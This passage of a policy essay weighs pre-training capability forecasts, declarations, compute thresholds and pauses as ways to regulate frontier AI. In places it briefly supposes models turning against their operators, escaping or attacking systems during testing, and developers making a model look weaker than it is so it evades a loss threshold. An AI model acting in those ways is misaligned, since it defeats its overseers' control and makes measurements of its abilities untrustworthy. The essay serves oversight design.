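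| 60- to 90-day wait, as above | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent evidence, and their ranges are wide. If they are even roughly right, a six-week review would reduce a country's research lead very little. It would also delay AI development very little, so supporters should not present declarations as a way to slow AI down. The review's value would have to come from what reviewers learn and what developers do in response.

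The delay is more serious for a single company, because it sells its new model six weeks later. A rule that covered every US developer would delay its American competitors too, and developers could shorten the wait by filing while their last small experiments were running. Chinese competitors would still be outside the rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the output of American models and could steal American methods. This would reduce China's gain from an American delay, but it would not slow a rival that had its own ideas and enough chips.

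### Secrecy and the fear of a race

To judge a forecast, reviewers need the results of small trial runs and some account of the training recipe, so a useful declaration would contain trade secrets. A regulator that held such files for every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models that are designed to limit this risk. Before releasing a model, developers would file a high-level description of it, its size, its training data and its test results. They would not need a licence, and the government would keep the register confidential. The plan limits the risk by asking little of developers. Officials would know which models existed, but they could not use the register to check a forecast in detail.

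Some secrets matter less than companies assume. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they helped competitors, arguing that shared safety measures were more urgent. But past losses show how well a company is doing, not its methods, so their publication doesn't suggest that OpenAI would disclose its training recipe.

A developer could also seal its forecast and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the document and that changes if a single word does. The developer could later prove that it had not altered the forecast. But because the regulator could not read a sealed forecast before the run, it could use the forecast only to score the developer afterward, not to decide whether the run should start.

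Publishing forecasts could also speed up competition. If a company says publicly that its next model has a 60 percent chance of being able to do the work of the company's own researchers, rivals and foreign governments may hurry to catch up, and investors may fund the rivals. Filing forecasts confidentially would avoid much of this, though leaks are likely.

Ignorance about a rival's progress can also drive a race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force partly in response. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had very few. One expert surveyed by Schuett and colleagues suggested that AI companies should tell each other their training plans to prevent mistaken beliefs about who has what. Whether a declaration calms or alarms rivals depends mostly on whether they would otherwise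 have assumed something worse.

### Small firms, small runs and inexpert regulators

Compliance costs are a bigger burden for small companies. If preparing and defending a declaration costs $5 million, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million run but 25 percent to that of a $20 million run. Established developers also have years of training records to forecast from. A newcomer without them would make worse predictions, score badly and face closer scrutiny, which would benefit its larger competitors.

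Applying the requirement only to training runs above a set size removes most of this burden, because a company that can afford a frontier run can usually afford the paperwork. Newcomers at the frontier would still be at a disadvantage. A regulator could let them predict wide ranges in return for stronger safeguards, and give them anonymized figures on how far off other developers' forecasts were.

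But a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A rule that applies at 10²⁶ operations would not cover a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵, and better methods make smaller runs more capable every year. A limit based on training loss would be harder to avoid, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

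Examining a company's total computing use is better than searching for a perfect threshold. Larsen and Dean want developers to disclose how they divide all their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their illustration, 64 percent goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. The auditor could ask about any large block of computing that had no declaration, whatever the size of the individual runs.

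Staffing the regulator with competent people is a harder problem, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies, which can pay them far more than a government can. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that without an agreed standard for judging complicated safety arguments, officials could treat two companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover is criticising a scheme in which companies must convince outside auditors before they deploy a model, but reviewers of pre-run declarations would have even less evidence to work with.

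Scoring a forecast is much easier than approving a training run. An official can compare a forecast of 50 to 70 percent with a result of 74 percent without knowing how the developer trained the model, whereas deciding whether a planned run is acceptably safe takes expert judgment. This is a good argument for scoring forecasts first and requiring approval later. The regulator would learn which forecasts deserved trust before it had to rely on one to make a decision, although it would have no power to stop a dangerous run in the meantime.

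### Accurate forecasts of the wrong thing

A developer might predict 40 benchmark scores almost perfectly and win approval, even though none of the 40 measured whether the model would turn against its operators. Westover expects something like this from any system of safety arguments today, and argues that companies would probably go on taking the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval". Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, and the commercial pressure to continue is enormous.

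A prediction can be correct but concern the wrong outcome, as in one of the older trials that Kaplan and Irvin list. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Patients entered the main comparison only after a drug had been shown to suppress their irregular heartbeats, so the doctors' prediction about heartbeats was correct. Yet over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

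A trial that measured deaths directly helped those patients, and better scoring would not have. No such trial exists for how a model behaves when it has a real chance to escape. As Hubinger's objection implies, a regulator should never treat good forecasts as proof of safety. It is doubtful that officials would hold to that with billions of dollars waiting on their decision, and this may be the requirement's most serious drawback.

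### Is it enough to test finished models?

Many people would skip the forecast and test the model once it exists. Testing measures the model directly instead of estimating its abilities before training, when the least is known about them. It also requires no theory of how abilities emerge, reveals fewer trade secrets, and already has the support of most experts in the 2024 survey. If developers keep a dangerous model secure until it passes, it is not obvious what an earlier forecast adds.

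The reply depends on whether the model is actually contained. Someone can steal a model before testers have finished with it, and thieves could also take the methods behind a model that the company never deploys. The model may also attack outside systems during the tests. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The plan can fail even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

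A forecast is worth the effort when a precaution takes longer to put in place than the time between testing and release. Examples include physical security and hiring specialist testers. Filters on a model's answers usually don't need a forecast, because a company can build them in that time. For a model well behind the frontier, testing the finished product should be enough.

### Is only a halt enough?

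Others think declarations, tests and waiting periods would not make AI development safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not make this safe, so the driver has to stop. Häggström now thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85.

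The limits of forecasting strengthen this view. If nobody can predict the abilities that matter most, an honest developer would admit this in its declaration, and it is hard to see why a reviewer should then approve the run. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, and to resume only if China seems determined to race, and then slowly.

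In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards a pause as a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position. For example, a country might stop for a year, lose its lead and then restart in a hurry. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. These objections apply to stopping alone or briefly, and have less force against a verified agreement that included China, though no such agreement exists.

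A declaration rule would stop frontier training if the regulator refused every run whose developer admitted not knowing what the model would be able to do. The regulator could instead allow these runs under stronger security and isolation, and training would continue at some risk. Forecasting research cannot settle which policy is right, because that depends on how much danger people will accept and what they expect their rivals to do.

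Predictions would be useful even during a halt. Westover wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and someone would have to judge when that science was good enough. Developers could keep training small models during the ban, state in advance how each would behave, and have outsiders score the predictions.
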